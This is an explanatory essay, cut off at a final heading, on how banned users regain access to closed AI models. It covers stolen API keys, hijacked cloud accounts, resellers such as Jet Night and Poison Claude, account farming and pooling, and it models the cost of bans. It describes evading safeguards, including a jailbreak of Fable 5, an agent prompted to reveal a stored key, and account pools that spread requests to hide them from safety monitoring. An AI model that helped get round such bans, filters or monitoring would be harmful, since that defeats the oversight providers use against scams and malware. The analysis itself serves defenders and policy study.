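# How banned users regain access to closed AI models through stolen keys, bulk accounts and resellers

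## What does an account ban take away, and how does that differ from releasing a model's weights?

Companies distribute large language models in two main ways. A closed model stays on the computers of its developer and a few cloud partners, and customers send it text and get text back without receiving a copy of the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the billions of numbers produced by training that a computer needs to run the model, as files that anyone can download, copy and modify. Anthropic's Claude models are closed, and so are the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, though OpenAI has also published some open-weight models under the name gpt-oss.

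A common argument for keeping a model's weights private is that the company can close the account of a customer who uses the model to run a scam or write malware. It can't cut off someone who has downloaded the weights. The argument assumes that closing the account hinders misuse, but banned users do come back by using credentials stolen from other customers, opening new accounts, or buying access from unofficial resellers. How much a ban takes away from them depends on what each company that handles their requests can see and block.

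### The path of a request

In the simplest case, a person signs in to a chat website, or a program sends a request through the API, the interface that lets software use a model running on someone else's computers. An API request includes an API key, a secret string that identifies the account to charge. The provider's servers look up the account, pass the text to the model and send back the answer. The provider can therefore read the prompt and the answer, and it knows the request's network address and whatever the account holder supplied at sign-up, such as an email address and a payment card. But it does not know who is typing, because anyone who has the key can use the account, and a business that builds an app on the API may have thousands of users behind a single key.

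The provider has two kinds of control. An account-level control acts on a customer through a ban, a spending limit, an identity check or a review of past use. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes one such review. Automated systems flag a conversation, trained staff read it alongside the user's behaviour over time, and the company revokes access if they find a serious enough violation.

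Request-level safeguards apply to every exchange, no matter who sends the request. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and they also filter inputs and outputs. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has such filters for cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that smaller AI systems called classifiers check each exchange as it happens. When they detect a potentially harmful task, they block Fable 5 from answering, and the request goes to a less capable model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic deliberately sets the classifiers to flag many requests that are probably harmless, so they also affect honest programmers. The company also thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around the safeguards.

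Someone using a stolen key faces the same classifiers as the key's owner. However, providers relax the safeguards for some customers they have vetted. Claude Mythos 5, for example, is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, and at launch Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. The protection applied to each request then depends on the account, so a stolen login to such an account would be worth much more.

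Many organisations reach these models through a cloud company, which holds their account. On Bedrock, the model service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the developer hands over its software and AWS runs a copy in accounts that only AWS controls. AWS states that developers cannot see the service's logs or the customers' prompts and answers. So if a Bedrock customer misuses Claude, AWS has to notice and act. Under AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, the company may email a customer to ask about a suspected violation, and may suspend one who breaks the terms or does not reply. For Fable 5, AWS stores all traffic for up to 30 days, with an exemption for some enterprise customers until the end of 2026, and its staff may read what the classifiers flag. AWS does not share the stored text with Anthropic.

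Microsoft has a similar arrangement for OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud and tells customers that OpenAI has no access to their prompts. Microsoft runs the filters, reviews samples of suspicious traffic, and can slow or suspend an account. It also lets approved customers opt out of storage and human review, although automated review may continue.

Google's platform, long called Vertex AI, has stricter rules for the most capable models. Google Cloud normally logs prompts only after its classifiers detect something suspicious. For every version of Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, it logs all prompts and answers and keeps them for up to 30 days. Customers who want Fable 5 or Mythos 5 must agree to share that data with Anthropic. Under these published terms, Anthropic can examine how people use Fable 5 through Google but not through Amazon.

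A developer's ban therefore covers only accounts on its own service. If Anthropic closes a person's account, any AWS account that person holds stays open until AWS finds a reason to close it.

### Why companies ban accounts, and how many they ban

Misuse is the obvious reason to ban an account. OpenAI lists scams, violence and child exploitation among the common violations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a range of cases, including hacking, influence campaigns, surveillance and biological misuse.

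Companies also ban people because of their location. Anthropic's grounds for a ban include creating an account from an unsupported location, as well as repeated misuse and breaches of its terms. It also refuses service to entities more than half owned by companies based in unsupported regions. OpenAI warns in *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* that it may suspend people who use its services in such a country or offer access from one, which is broad enough to cover resellers. But location is easy to disguise. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had banned a cluster of accounts it attributed to a pro-Russian influence operation, whose users had got past the restriction on Russia with VPNs, which make traffic appear to come from somewhere else.

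Other grounds for a ban concern the account itself, whatever its holder types into it. OpenAI's list, as the Chinese business news site 每经网 summarised it in *ChatGPT突然大规模封号，包括付费用户* (2026), includes improper sharing of accounts and API keys, security anomalies and failure to complete a required identity check. Opening an account under false pretences is another such ground. A total of banned accounts therefore includes both criminals and people who shared a password or live in a country where the service isn't offered.

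Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. Earlier editions gave far lower figures: 1.1 million for the second half of 2024 (February 2025 edition), 690,000 for the first half of 2025 (August 2025 edition) and 1.45 million for the second half of 2025 (January 2026 edition). Anthropic doesn't explain the latest, almost eightfold rise or break the total down by reason for the ban. The rise doesn't come from the company's decision to describe the bans as enforcing its terms of service and regional rule as well as its Usage Policy, because it had already made that change when it reported the 1.45 million. More users, better detection and a surge in mass-produced accounts could each have contributed, but it is impossible to tell from the published figures how much each did.

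Users filed 398,000 appeals in the same six months of 2026, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, or a little over one for every ten appeals. In late 2024, it reversed about one for every 24.

OpenAI publishes no comparable figure. Its *Trust & transparency* page covers government requests and child-safety reports but gives no total of banned accounts. The company does report figures under the European Union's Digital Services Act, but these count actions rather than banned accounts. The *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that one piece of content can lead to several actions and that OpenAI classifies warnings as suspensions. OpenAI's reports on malicious use count networks, and OpenAI (2025) put the total at more than 40 since February 2024. When a wave of bans hit ChatGPT users in November 2026, including subscribers paying $200 a month, OpenAI again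 gave no total, 每经网 reported.

None of these figures is a count of people. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three AI laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and accuses them of distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. Those accounts produced more than 16 million exchanges, or about 700 each. Account totals can also undercount users, since one shared account may serve many people. The 11.4 million bans could represent far fewer users, some of whom lost hundreds of accounts, and the total doesn't show how many users were back the next day.

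### What publication gives up

A person who downloads open weights needs no account with the developer, no key and, once the files are on disk, no connection to anyone. The developer can take down the download page, but existing copies will keep working and their owners can share them. If the developer later finds a dangerous weakness and publishes a corrected version, anyone who prefers the old version can still get it.

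Releasing a model's weights also lets users remove the safeguards that act on individual requests. Filters are separate programs that run alongside a model, so people who run the model on their own machines can leave them out. Refusals are trained into the weights, but users can remove them by fine-tuning, which means continuing the model's training on a fairly small set of new examples, in this case examples that comply with requests the model used to refuse. Customers can fine-tune some closed models too, but only on the provider's machines and under its supervision. Microsoft, for instance, tests the models that customers fine-tune on Azure for harmful responses and rates each one as deployable or not.

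Private use of open weights also leaves the developer no record for a classifier to scan or a reviewer to read, so no company could produce a count of an open model's abusers to compare with Anthropic's 11.4 million. A developer can forbid misuse in its licence and sue under it, but it first has to learn of the misuse.

Some of this oversight returns when users pay a cloud company to run an open model, as many do because large models need expensive hardware. The company can see their traffic and close their accounts. AWS reserves the right to suspend access to any model on Bedrock. It keeps flagged traffic from OpenAI's closed models for up to 30 days but exempts OpenAI's open gpt-oss models from that rule, without explaining why. If AWS cuts off a user's access to gpt-oss, the user can run the same files elsewhere, which isn't possible with a closed model.

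### Four powers

The word "revocable" covers at least four powers that the provider of a closed model has, and some are much stronger than others.

The provider can stop an account by disabling its login or key, so that the next request fails. It needs nobody else's cooperation to do this on its own service.

Stopping a person is much harder, because the provider has to recognise that person under a new name. OpenAI says a ban may extend to the user's other accounts and include steps to detect new ones. In a letter to Canada's minister for AI, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, described a case in which this failed. In June 2025 OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account of the person who later carried out the attack in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The company discovered a second account only after the perpetrator's name became public. O'Leary did not say when that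 account was opened, so the case does not prove that the person returned after the ban, but it shows that OpenAI's system for spotting repeat violators had not connected the two accounts.

A banned user can also switch to another company's model. OpenAI (2025) reported that an influence operation Anthropic exposed was the work of an actor OpenAI had disrupted a year earlier. Stopping a person therefore depends partly on what companies tell each other. For example, OpenAI began investigating a scam operation in Cambodia after a lead from WhatsApp (OpenAI, *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation*, 2026).

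The provider can also change the safeguards for all users at once, without identifying any of them. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon reported a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Within about two weeks, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, according to the company, blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier applies to all Fable 5 users, who now have more of their harmless coding requests blocked as well.

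Finally, the provider can withdraw a model. The same report led the US government to bar Anthropic on June 12 from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company disputed the reasons but moved the same day to switch off both models for all customers. Fortune (2026) also reported the shutdown and noted that Anthropic's less powerful models stayed available. Fable 5 came back on July 1, after the government had lifted the controls, and access through the three big cloud platforms was to follow separately.

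The order concerned only foreign nationals, but Anthropic shut out everyone. It could withdraw a model from hundreds of millions of people within hours, but it later explained that it had no reliable way to verify their nationality in real time.

A developer that has published its model's weights has none of these four powers over the copies. The provider of a closed model has all four in principle, but the simplest way to use them assumes that the account belongs to the person using it. A stolen key gives access to a victim's account, and a reseller's account may serve many customers the provider doesn't know about. Which of the four powers does the provider still have when access is stolen or resold?

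## How do stolen keys and hijacked cloud accounts give access to closed models?

In May 2024 the cloud-security company Sysdig described an intruder who broke into a network through a flaw in a common web framework, found credentials for Amazon's cloud, and then tried to run Anthropic's Claude on the victim's account. According to TechRadar's *LLM services are being hit by hackers*, Sysdig also recovered a script that tested credentials for ten AI services, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google. Sysdig called the practice LLMjacking, which means using a language model through stolen credentials at the victim's expense.

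A banned user with a stolen API key or cloud login doesn't need to open a new account, because the victim's account has already passed any checks the provider makes. An API key from OpenAI or Anthropic lets its holder send requests until somebody disables it. A login to a company's cloud account can give far more access, since the user may be able to enable new models, create more keys and search the company's other systems.

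### Where the credentials come from

Some keys leak because programmers leave them in code that they publish. One gang collected keys this way, according to Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem*, which cites *The Rise of LLMJacking*, a report by Google's threat-intelligence group and its incident-response business Mandiant that Google published on November 2, 2026. More often, the intruders used a stolen cloud credential, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills*. One group ran a fake sign-up page for a club of AI users and tricked visitors into pasting in data that contained an active access token. Because such a token shows that its owner has already logged in, the thieves needed neither the password nor the second factor.

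Attackers also steal keys with infostealers, malware that copies saved passwords from an infected computer. According to ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約*, Google reported in September 2026 that newer versions also search developers' machines for the settings files of AI tools. Those files often hold paid API keys in plain text.

Thieves have also begun to automate the theft of credentials. In one case from the second quarter of 2026, an attacker used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of credentials in under six hours. Google also found a server with a dashboard for sorting and checking more than 23,800 stolen secrets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). These included API keys for both cloud and AI services, so only some would give access to a closed model, and some of the keys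 had probably stopped working.

Intruders can also steal a customer's key from a supplier. On October 16, 2026, intruders got into an old system belonging to OpenCode, which makes a widely used coding agent. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* explains that OpenCode's Console service stores a team's keys centrally, so that members can use the models without seeing the keys. This also puts many customers' keys in one place. OpenCode said the breach affected 1.4% of Console users. Some of them soon found charges of several hundred dollars on their AI accounts, and a few reported more than $1,000, according to UA.News' *OpenCode Console incident affected 1.4% of users*.

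### From a working credential to a paying customer

Thieves test a credential before they use or sell it. The intruder in Sysdig's first case sent only the requests needed to learn what the credentials allowed and how large the account's quota was. The gang that took keys from published code tested them with requests too small to trigger the victims' security alerts.

If a victim's cloud account has no AI models switched on, the thief can often switch them on. Sysdig's follow-up report, *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024), described intruders trying this and warned companies not to treat a disabled model as a security measure. In several of Mandiant's cases from 2026, intruders turned on AI services that the victims had left off. A company can therefore receive a large bill for models it has never used.

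Business Standard's *LLMJacking* describes a May 2026 case studied by the security company CrowdStrike. The intruder had a long-lasting key to a cloud account, but the cloud service at first refused access to its AI models. After gaining wider permissions, the intruder completed the service's access requirements through the administrator's console and sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before the service's rate limits slowed the traffic. The requests varied in length and went to several models in several regions. Many appeared to come from customers whose traffic the intruder was routing through the victim's account.

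Google calls the services that sell such access LLM Mixers. A customer buys a subscription and sends the service a request. According to Clubic's *Abonnements IA à prix cassés pour les clients*, the service forwards the request to the model with one of its stolen keys and returns the answer, and the key's owner pays for the use. The mixers pool keys from many victims and meter each customer's use, much as a legitimate reseller would.

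The people who run the mixers often leave the break-ins to others. Google noticed that some groups break into companies while others sell the access, and in one investigation it saw two separate groups cooperate, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*. Morin (2026) points out in *LLMjacking* that a buyer of stolen AI access needs no technical skill, so a banned user doesn't have to know how to steal it.

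### Why the provider sees a customer in good standing

A request made with a stolen key carries valid credentials for a real company's account, which has a payment record and perhaps years of ordinary use. The provider treats the calls as normal consumption and bills the customer, as Infor.pl explains. The request's network address may not expose the thief either. Some intruders in Google's cases ran their forwarding software inside the victim's own cloud account, which could make the requests look like the company's own traffic. Another registered a web domain that resembled the name of one of the victim's internal machines and used it to supply the company's AI access to a resale service.

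An earlier ban doesn't stop the thief, because the victim's account has different sign-up details and the provider has no reason to connect it with the banned one.

If a classifier flags a series of requests for malware, the account name in the provider's records is the victim's. Theft shifts both the blame and the cost to the legitimate account holder, as Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* notes. The provider could suspend the whole account, but this would also shut down any software the victim had built on the model. Google Cloud tries to avoid that by restricting compromised customers as narrowly as possible, and it slows malicious traffic where it suspects AI misuse, according to SecurityBrief UK. Amazon emails customers about suspected violations, which may also help because the victim might not yet know about the theft.

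The provider can still disable the key as soon as it learns of the theft, and any new safeguard or model withdrawal affects the thief along with everyone else. But disabling the key doesn't stop the person who was using it, because the provider doesn't know who that is.

Even an expert victim can miss a theft for weeks, although it knows its own habits and should be better placed to notice. METR, a research organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, had a key stolen in March 2026 (METR, 2026). One of its researchers had put a web application for running AI agents on a personal cloud server, and a bug silently turned off the login page. The attacker found the site, prompted an agent to reveal the key, and spent the next three weeks using publicly available models on METR's account. The credits used would have cost about $600,000, but the model's developer had given them to METR for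 free.

METR gives several reasons why nobody noticed. It regularly runs very large experiments, so heavy use looked normal, and its staff were used to odd error messages about rate limits. Not all users of its internal dashboard could see the data on rate-limited requests. METR also wasn't paying for the credits, so it received no bill that might have raised concern. At the time, it couldn't set a spending limit on that kind of key.

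METR also holds keys to unreleased models and to models without their usual safeguards. It keeps these behind stricter barriers and believes the thief reached none of them. But in May it received a tip that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and possibly to gain access to frontier models.

Cost also revealed many of the known thefts, so small ones are easy to miss. Crystal Morin, a strategist at Sysdig, says in IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?* that an attacker who doesn't automate a very high volume of requests might escape attention. A banned user who stole one key and sent a few dozen short questions a day would add little to a large company's bill and would probably not appear in any statistics.

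### How much theft investigators have seen

Sysdig's report of May 2024 gave the first widely quoted figure, $46,000 a day. This was Sysdig's calculation of the most a thief could cost a victim by using Claude 2 as much as the account allowed, not a bill that any victim had received. In September 2024 Sysdig calculated a higher figure, more than $100,000 a day, for Claude 3 Opus, a more expensive model.

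In its September report, Sysdig also counted more than 85,000 requests that attackers had made to Amazon's Bedrock over several months. They usually sent a few hundred a day, but they sent 61,000 within three hours on July 11 and another 15,000 on July 24. Those two bursts made up nearly nine tenths of the total. Sysdig reported a tenfold rise in requests during July, but with traffic this uneven, a single very active attacker could have caused it.

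Sysdig also reported that the attackers' motives ranged from free personal use to selling access to people whose AI provider had banned them, or to buyers in countries under sanctions. It did not say how many banned users bought access. The user it described in most detail was a student at a Russian university who was using Claude for a degree project about a chatbot for timetables and grades. Sysdig thought the student's prompts had passed through a bot outside Russia. The student faced a restriction on a whole country, so we can learn little from the case about people who lost an account for misuse.

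By early 2026, researchers were describing an organised market. Pillar Security, an AI-security company, observed a campaign in December 2025 and January 2026 that it named Operation Bizarre Bazaar. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reported that Pillar's honeypots, decoy systems set up to attract attackers, recorded 35,000 attack sessions, or 972 a day. Pillar traced a supply chain in which one set of machines searched the internet for unprotected AI systems, another tested them, and a marketplace sold access to more than 30 AI providers at 40 to 60% below the usual price. Morin took this as confirmation that LLMjacking had become a commercial trade.

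However, the 35,000 sessions are poor evidence about closed models. The attackers were looking for systems left open to the internet without a password. Common targets included software for running open-weight models on one's own machines and servers that accept requests in OpenAI's format, which many people also use for models they host themselves. Attackers also looked for servers that connect AI systems to a company's files and databases. Pillar attributed that search to someone else, and by the end of January it made up 60% of the attack traffic. Some unprotected chatbots on the list may have run on closed models, but the session count doesn't separate them. And since the honeypots were decoys, each session records an attempt on a fake target, not a theft of access to Claude or ChatGPT. The marketplace is better evidence of such theft, if it really delivered what it advertised.

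Google's report of November 2 is more useful here because it draws on incidents that Mandiant handled and the charges that followed. The victims were in finance, retail, technology and transport, in North America, South America and the Asia-Pacific region. Charges in some incidents exceeded $100,000 in a single day, and at some organisations they reached $1 million before the attackers lost access. Actual charges had thus reached the level Sysdig calculated two years earlier, though they were for newer models.

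The best-documented reseller in the report is a service called Jet Night. It sold an unlimited plan for about $60 a month, supposedly with access to the most advanced models, while a comparable legitimate subscription cost between $100 and $250. Google concluded from this gap that Jet Night could make a profit only with stolen keys. A low price is weak proof on its own, because a dishonest seller can also save money by supplying a cheaper model than it advertises. But Google had also identified an attacker who was feeding stolen keys to the service. That attacker made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours and left one victim with token costs of nearly $1 million. (Tokens are the fragments of words by which providers measure use.)

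That works out at more than 17 calls a second and roughly $2 a call. It would take a month's payments from about 16,000 subscribers, at $60 each, to cover the bill that Jet Night's supplier ran up in a working day. The reseller's income is clearly a small fraction of the victim's loss, but a thief who pays nothing for access can sell it at almost any price.

Google's threat report of November 16 described a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one operator's control, that used leaked credentials to make millions of calls in about 24 hours. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) also reports that the prices Google found at the mixers ranged from $0.10 to $25 per million tokens. The mixers sold both jailbroken and ordinary frontier models, so we can't work out the discount on any particular model from this range.

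Key theft also hurts small firms. Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* describes three developers in Mexico whose Google key was allegedly stolen in February 2026. Their normal bill was $180 a month, but one of them wrote on Reddit that the thief ran up $82,000 in two days.

None of these sources gives a worldwide count of thefts, and nobody has published a figure for how many of the world's requests to closed models are made with stolen credentials. Mandiant mentions "several" incidents, but its clients are likely to be large companies that have lost a lot. Jamie Collier, an adviser in Google's threat-intelligence group, said that the group had seen only a handful of cases at the start of 2026 and that an entire ecosystem was now emerging, Infor.pl reported. The growth seems real, since Google, CrowdStrike and Sysdig all describe it from their own investigations,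 though all three also sell security services.

### What people do with stolen access

Much of the early use harmed only the person billed for it. About 95% of the prompts Sysdig captured in 2024 were roleplay, in which the user talks to the model as if it were a character in a story, and most of these conversations were sexual. Other users asked the model to help with a puzzle or extract text from images. About 80% of the prompts were in English and 10% in Korean.

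But Sysdig could read these prompts only because the thieves hadn't checked whether the victim's account was recording them. Some intruders avoided accounts that kept records, and others turned the recording off. The sample probably understates malicious use, because a criminal planning something serious has more reason to be careful than someone writing erotic fiction. The sample also predates most of the resale trade and the coding agents that hackers now use.

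Hackers have a motive to steal access for their own work, because a stolen key spares them the cost of premium models and computing power. Google said in September 2026 that this cost was one of the main barriers for attackers who want to use AI. In November Google described an exposed server on which an AI system compared versions of web applications before and after a security fix, worked out what the flaw had been, wrote an attack and launched it without human help. The system had API keys for several frontier models as well as models running locally. The case shows attackers using closed models, but Help Net Security's account doesn't say whether the operator had stolen the keys or paid for them.

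The report of November 2 describes an intruder who hijacked a victim's cloud account and used it to host AI agents and a public gateway to several frontier models. The intruder, who was reselling AI access, also installed a backdoor on a compromised system that sent its instructions to a language model and executed the commands that came back, according to TechRadar.

Some other cases that news reports call LLMjacking involve no closed model. In June 2026 Sysdig described attackers who were using someone else's model to power an automated hacking tool. Morin saw this as a large shift from the days when people used stolen access for homework. But the model's owner hosted it and had left it open on the internet without a password, and Sysdig saw the attackers test the tool but not use it on another victim. eSecurity Planet's *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks*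 reports that Google suspects a China-linked espionage group of installing an open-weight model inside cloud accounts it had already broken into. The group was stealing computing power and didn't need an account with the model's developer, so no developer could have banned it.

The thief's purpose is sometimes unclear. OpenCode said the attackers who took its customers' keys were carrying out large-scale distillation, but experts who spoke to TechCrunch doubted this because nobody had shown that the attackers used the keys to train another model. CrowdStrike has also seen attackers run up AI charges solely to hurt the victim financially. When a mixer sends many customers' requests through one victim's account, the account's records may contain both a student's essay and a fraudster's phishing email.

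### What revoking a key achieves

Revoking a stolen key immediately stops anyone from using it. Jet Night announced several outages to its customers, and Google thinks they probably happened because victims discovered the break-ins and revoked their keys. The outages are evidence that revocation hurts even a well-supplied reseller, but its effect is limited, since the service must have recovered between outages.

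Resellers spread their traffic across several hijacked accounts so that the service continues when one loses access, according to Red Canary's *cloud service hijacking*. Customers may notice nothing, or may wait a few hours for new keys. They never hold the stolen key themselves, and revoking it doesn't tell the provider who they are.

A hijacked cloud account is harder to clean up than a stolen key. Intruders in Google's cases created extra accounts inside the victim's cloud, including one disguised as an internal tool for reducing bills. Revoking only the original credential leaves these accounts in place, so the victim has to find everything the intruder added to end the access. Another intruder kept creating and deleting short-lived accounts to get around per-account rate limits, while checking the victim's billing page to track costs. In a case that ITmedia describes, the intruder exported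 a key for a rogue account with editing rights and requested a larger allowance of graphics processors at the victim's expense.

A revocation that comes soon enough to save the victim money may still come too late to prevent misuse. Jet Night's supplier used nearly $1 million worth of tokens in less than eight hours, and the botnet made its millions of calls within about a day. METR's thief had access for three weeks. A person who wants help with one phishing campaign or one piece of malware may need far less time.

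The victim often acts first because the victim gets the bill. Providers can also step in when they learn of a breach. After the OpenCode theft, Anthropic and Google blocked keys they considered compromised, and OpenAI returned the credits its API customers had lost. The Mexican developers said Google had offered them no adjustment. When a provider insists on payment, it collects money for the stolen use, so the victim has the stronger financial reason to watch for it.

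Google's researchers found that some sellers offer "guaranteed access", according to LB.ua's *FT* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. If the provider blocks the account, these sellers give the buyer new credentials free of charge.

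## How are accounts replaced in bulk, and what does a ban then cost?

A seller who promises to replace every blocked account needs a steady supply of new ones. Thieves provide some, and others come from account farming, which means creating or buying accounts in bulk. If replacements are cheap, a ban costs a determined user very little, so the price of an account matters as much as the number of accounts that companies close.

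### Where the spare accounts come from

Many AI and cloud companies give new customers a free trial or credit. Account farmers sign up repeatedly under different names and collect the offer each time. According to *Free tokens for sale*, published in August 2026 by the identity-security company Okta, Amazon was giving new cloud customers $100 in credit that they could spend on AI models through Bedrock, and another $100 for completing certain activities. Google offers AI startups up to $350,000 in credit, and Anthropic offers startups up to $100,000, although they have to apply for Anthropic's.

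Okta also examined sign-ups at an AI video company that offers a free trial. It counted more than 105,000 attempts, probably by bots, from only 251 network addresses. Some used disposable email services, which suggests that somebody was trying to create fake accounts in bulk. The rate of attempts is unclear. The August report dates them to the three years from June 2023 to July 2026, but *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) gives the same figure for a single month of 2026. The average could therefore be fewer than 100 attempts a day or more than 3,000. Okta doesn't say how many succeeded.

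Farmers can also get paid accounts through payment fraud. Someone who subscribes with a stolen card can use the account until the cardholder notices the charge or the provider becomes suspicious. Okta and Google have described the abuse of free offers in much more detail than card fraud, so it isn't clear how many farmed accounts are paid for with stolen cards.

A user who doesn't want to farm accounts can buy them, and some of the accounts for sale belong to other people. Kirk, a director in Okta's threat-intelligence team, describes a file of stolen data that appeared on the messaging service Telegram on August 2, 2026. The data came from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries and included thousands of working login tokens for technology and AI companies.

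Sellers also offer accounts they have created themselves. One asked $40 for such an account at the video company, arguing that a hacked one was more likely to be shut down. That makes sense, because a created account has no rightful owner who might notice a stranger using it. But this seller had a history of cheating customers and falsely promised that the account's trial would turn into a paid membership.

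Kasada (2026), which sells bot protection, tracks prices on criminal marketplaces. In the first quarter of 2026, it counted sales of 13.2 million accounts that sellers had labelled as verified or protected by a second login step, for a total of $24.6 million, or less than $2 each. These figures cover online accounts of all kinds, so the average isn't the price of a Claude or ChatGPT account, but it suggests that passing an ordinary sign-up check adds little to an account's price. A convincing false identity costs more. One seller asked about $200 for a made-up Canadian identity with a supposedly unused social insurance number, and another $200 for extras including a bank card and a SIM card.

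### Two espionage groups and a reseller

State-linked hackers use the same methods as people looking for a discount. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes two groups linked to China, which Google calls UNC6201 and UNC5673.

The group UNC6201 tried to use a publicly available script that registers premium AI accounts and immediately cancels them. The script supposedly handles the whole process, including CAPTCHAs and text-message verification. Google sees the attempt as a way to get high-volume access to the most capable models while protecting the operation from bans, but doesn't say whether the script worked for the group.

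UNC5673, which has mainly targeted governments in South and Southeast Asia, used software to combine several Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts into an account pool managed by one operator. The users of a pool can share its costs, and if Anthropic closes the Claude accounts, they can still use Gemini and OpenAI's models. Pooling can also hide a user's behaviour from safety monitoring by spreading their requests across accounts. Both groups relied on software that anyone can obtain, so a banned user with modest technical skill could probably do something similar.

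Poison Claude, the reseller that Okta studied most closely, sells pooled access to the public for 5 to 15% of the official price per token. On its website, the operators say they can charge so little because they buy accounts that come with bonus credit, such as Amazon's $100. They add these accounts to a pool and send each customer's requests to one of them. Okta thinks the access to Amazon Bedrock probably came from fraudulent sign-ups, but it doesn't report having traced the accounts.

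A configuration mistake by the operators revealed that the service had 881 users, 872 of them active. The Hacker News reports that a similar service, which said it used startup credits, had nearly 970 users. Okta found more than half a dozen such advertisements and believes they are a fraction of the market. Chinese-language resellers, many of whose customers can't buy American models directly, appear to be more numerous and much larger. Okta reported Poison Claude to Anthropic and to Cloudflare, which protects websites from attack and was hiding the location of the reseller's server. Cloudflare put a phishing warning in front of the main site but, as of mid-July, had declined to act against a second address.

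Poison Claude's prices give a rough idea of what it can pay for an account. If the operators sell $100 of credit at 5 to 15% of the official price, they take in between $5 and $15. With Amazon's second $100, they could take in between $10 and $30. An account has to cost them less than that on average or they lose money. (Poison Claude also sells flat-rate plans, which may do better, since some subscribers won't use everything they have paid for.)

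A ban hurts such a seller only while the account has credit left. Jet Night's supplier ran up roughly $2 a call on its victim's bill, and at that rate $100 of credit lasts for about 50 calls. Shorter requests would make the credit last longer, but a busy pool could still use it up before Amazon had much behaviour to judge. Any total of banned accounts may include some that farmers had already used up and abandoned.

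### How much a ban adds to the price

For someone who just wants to use a model, the cost of bans depends on two quantities:

effective price = cost of an account ÷ usage obtained before the provider closes it

Suppose an account costs $5 and comes with enough credit for $100 worth of requests at the official price. If the user spends all of it, each dollar's worth of use costs 5 cents. If the provider bans the account after $20 of use, that rises to 25 cents. If an account costs $50 and the user spends all the credit, each dollar's worth costs 50 cents. If the provider both makes accounts cost $50 and bans them after $20 of use, it costs $2.50, far more than the $1 an honest customer pays.

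The formula assumes that usage is free. If a banned user opens a new account under a false name and pays the official price for usage, the formula gives only the extra cost of repeated bans.

A user who wants help with something harmful also has to get past the filters that check each request. In an invented example, one harmful request in 100 gets through, and every third blocked request gets an account banned. Each success then comes with an average of 99 blocked requests and 33 banned accounts, which cost $165 to replace at $5 each or $6,600 at $200 each.

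More generally, if *s* is the share of harmful requests that get through and *b* is the number of accounts lost per blocked request, a user loses *b*(1 − *s*)/*s* accounts on average for each request that gets through. The table uses invented figures, keeping *b* at one third and changing the strength of the filter.

| Harmful requests that get through | Accounts used per success | Cost at $5 an account | Cost at $200 an account |
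|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.33 | $1.67 | $67 |
| 1 in 10 | 3 | $15 | $600 |
| 1 in 100 | 33 | $165 | $6,600 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 333 | $1,665 | $66,600 |

The provider bans users equally readily in every row, but bans have little effect when the filter is weak. A user who gets half of all harmful requests through loses only one account for every three successes. With a strong filter and no bans, the user could keep trying and would pay only for the requests. Each control makes the other more valuable, and making accounts 40 times as expensive helps about as much as making the filter let through one fortieth as many harmful requests.

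These costs are averages, and luck makes a big difference. Under the same assumptions as the main example, about half of users would succeed within 69 requests and lose no more than 23 accounts. About one in ten would need more than 229 requests and lose at least 76 accounts.

### Where the calculation goes wrong

The example gives every request the same independent chance of success, which real attempts don't have. A person who finds a wording that works can reuse it, so the second success may cost almost nothing until the provider blocks that wording. Another person may try 1,000 versions of a request that the filter always catches. A pass rate of one in 100 could be the average of a few people who nearly always succeed and many who never do, in which case the figure of 33 accounts wouldn't apply to either group.

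If all 33 accounts share a payment card or a network address, the provider may find and ban the rest after banning the first. The user would then lose the whole $165 after three blocked requests. Google says providers can look for traces that account-pool software leaves in network data. Anthropic says it linked about 24,000 accounts to three AI laboratories, but by then those accounts had already produced millions of exchanges.

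A ban can also come too late, as with stolen keys, so someone who needs only one answer can treat the account as disposable from the start. Bans are more disruptive for a fraudster who needs the model every day, because each one interrupts the work as well as removing the account.

When one customer's requests get a pooled account closed, the reseller has to replace it and can spread the cost across all its customers. If a service the size of Poison Claude lost a $5 account and divided the cost among its 872 active users, each would pay about half a cent, so the customer who caused the ban would barely notice. The reseller has a good reason to drop that customer, but first has to work out whose requests were responsible.

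The calculation also does not account for how much money the user has. A $6,600 bill would deter most people who are merely curious and many small-time scammers, but it would be a minor expense for an espionage agency.

### What do market prices suggest?

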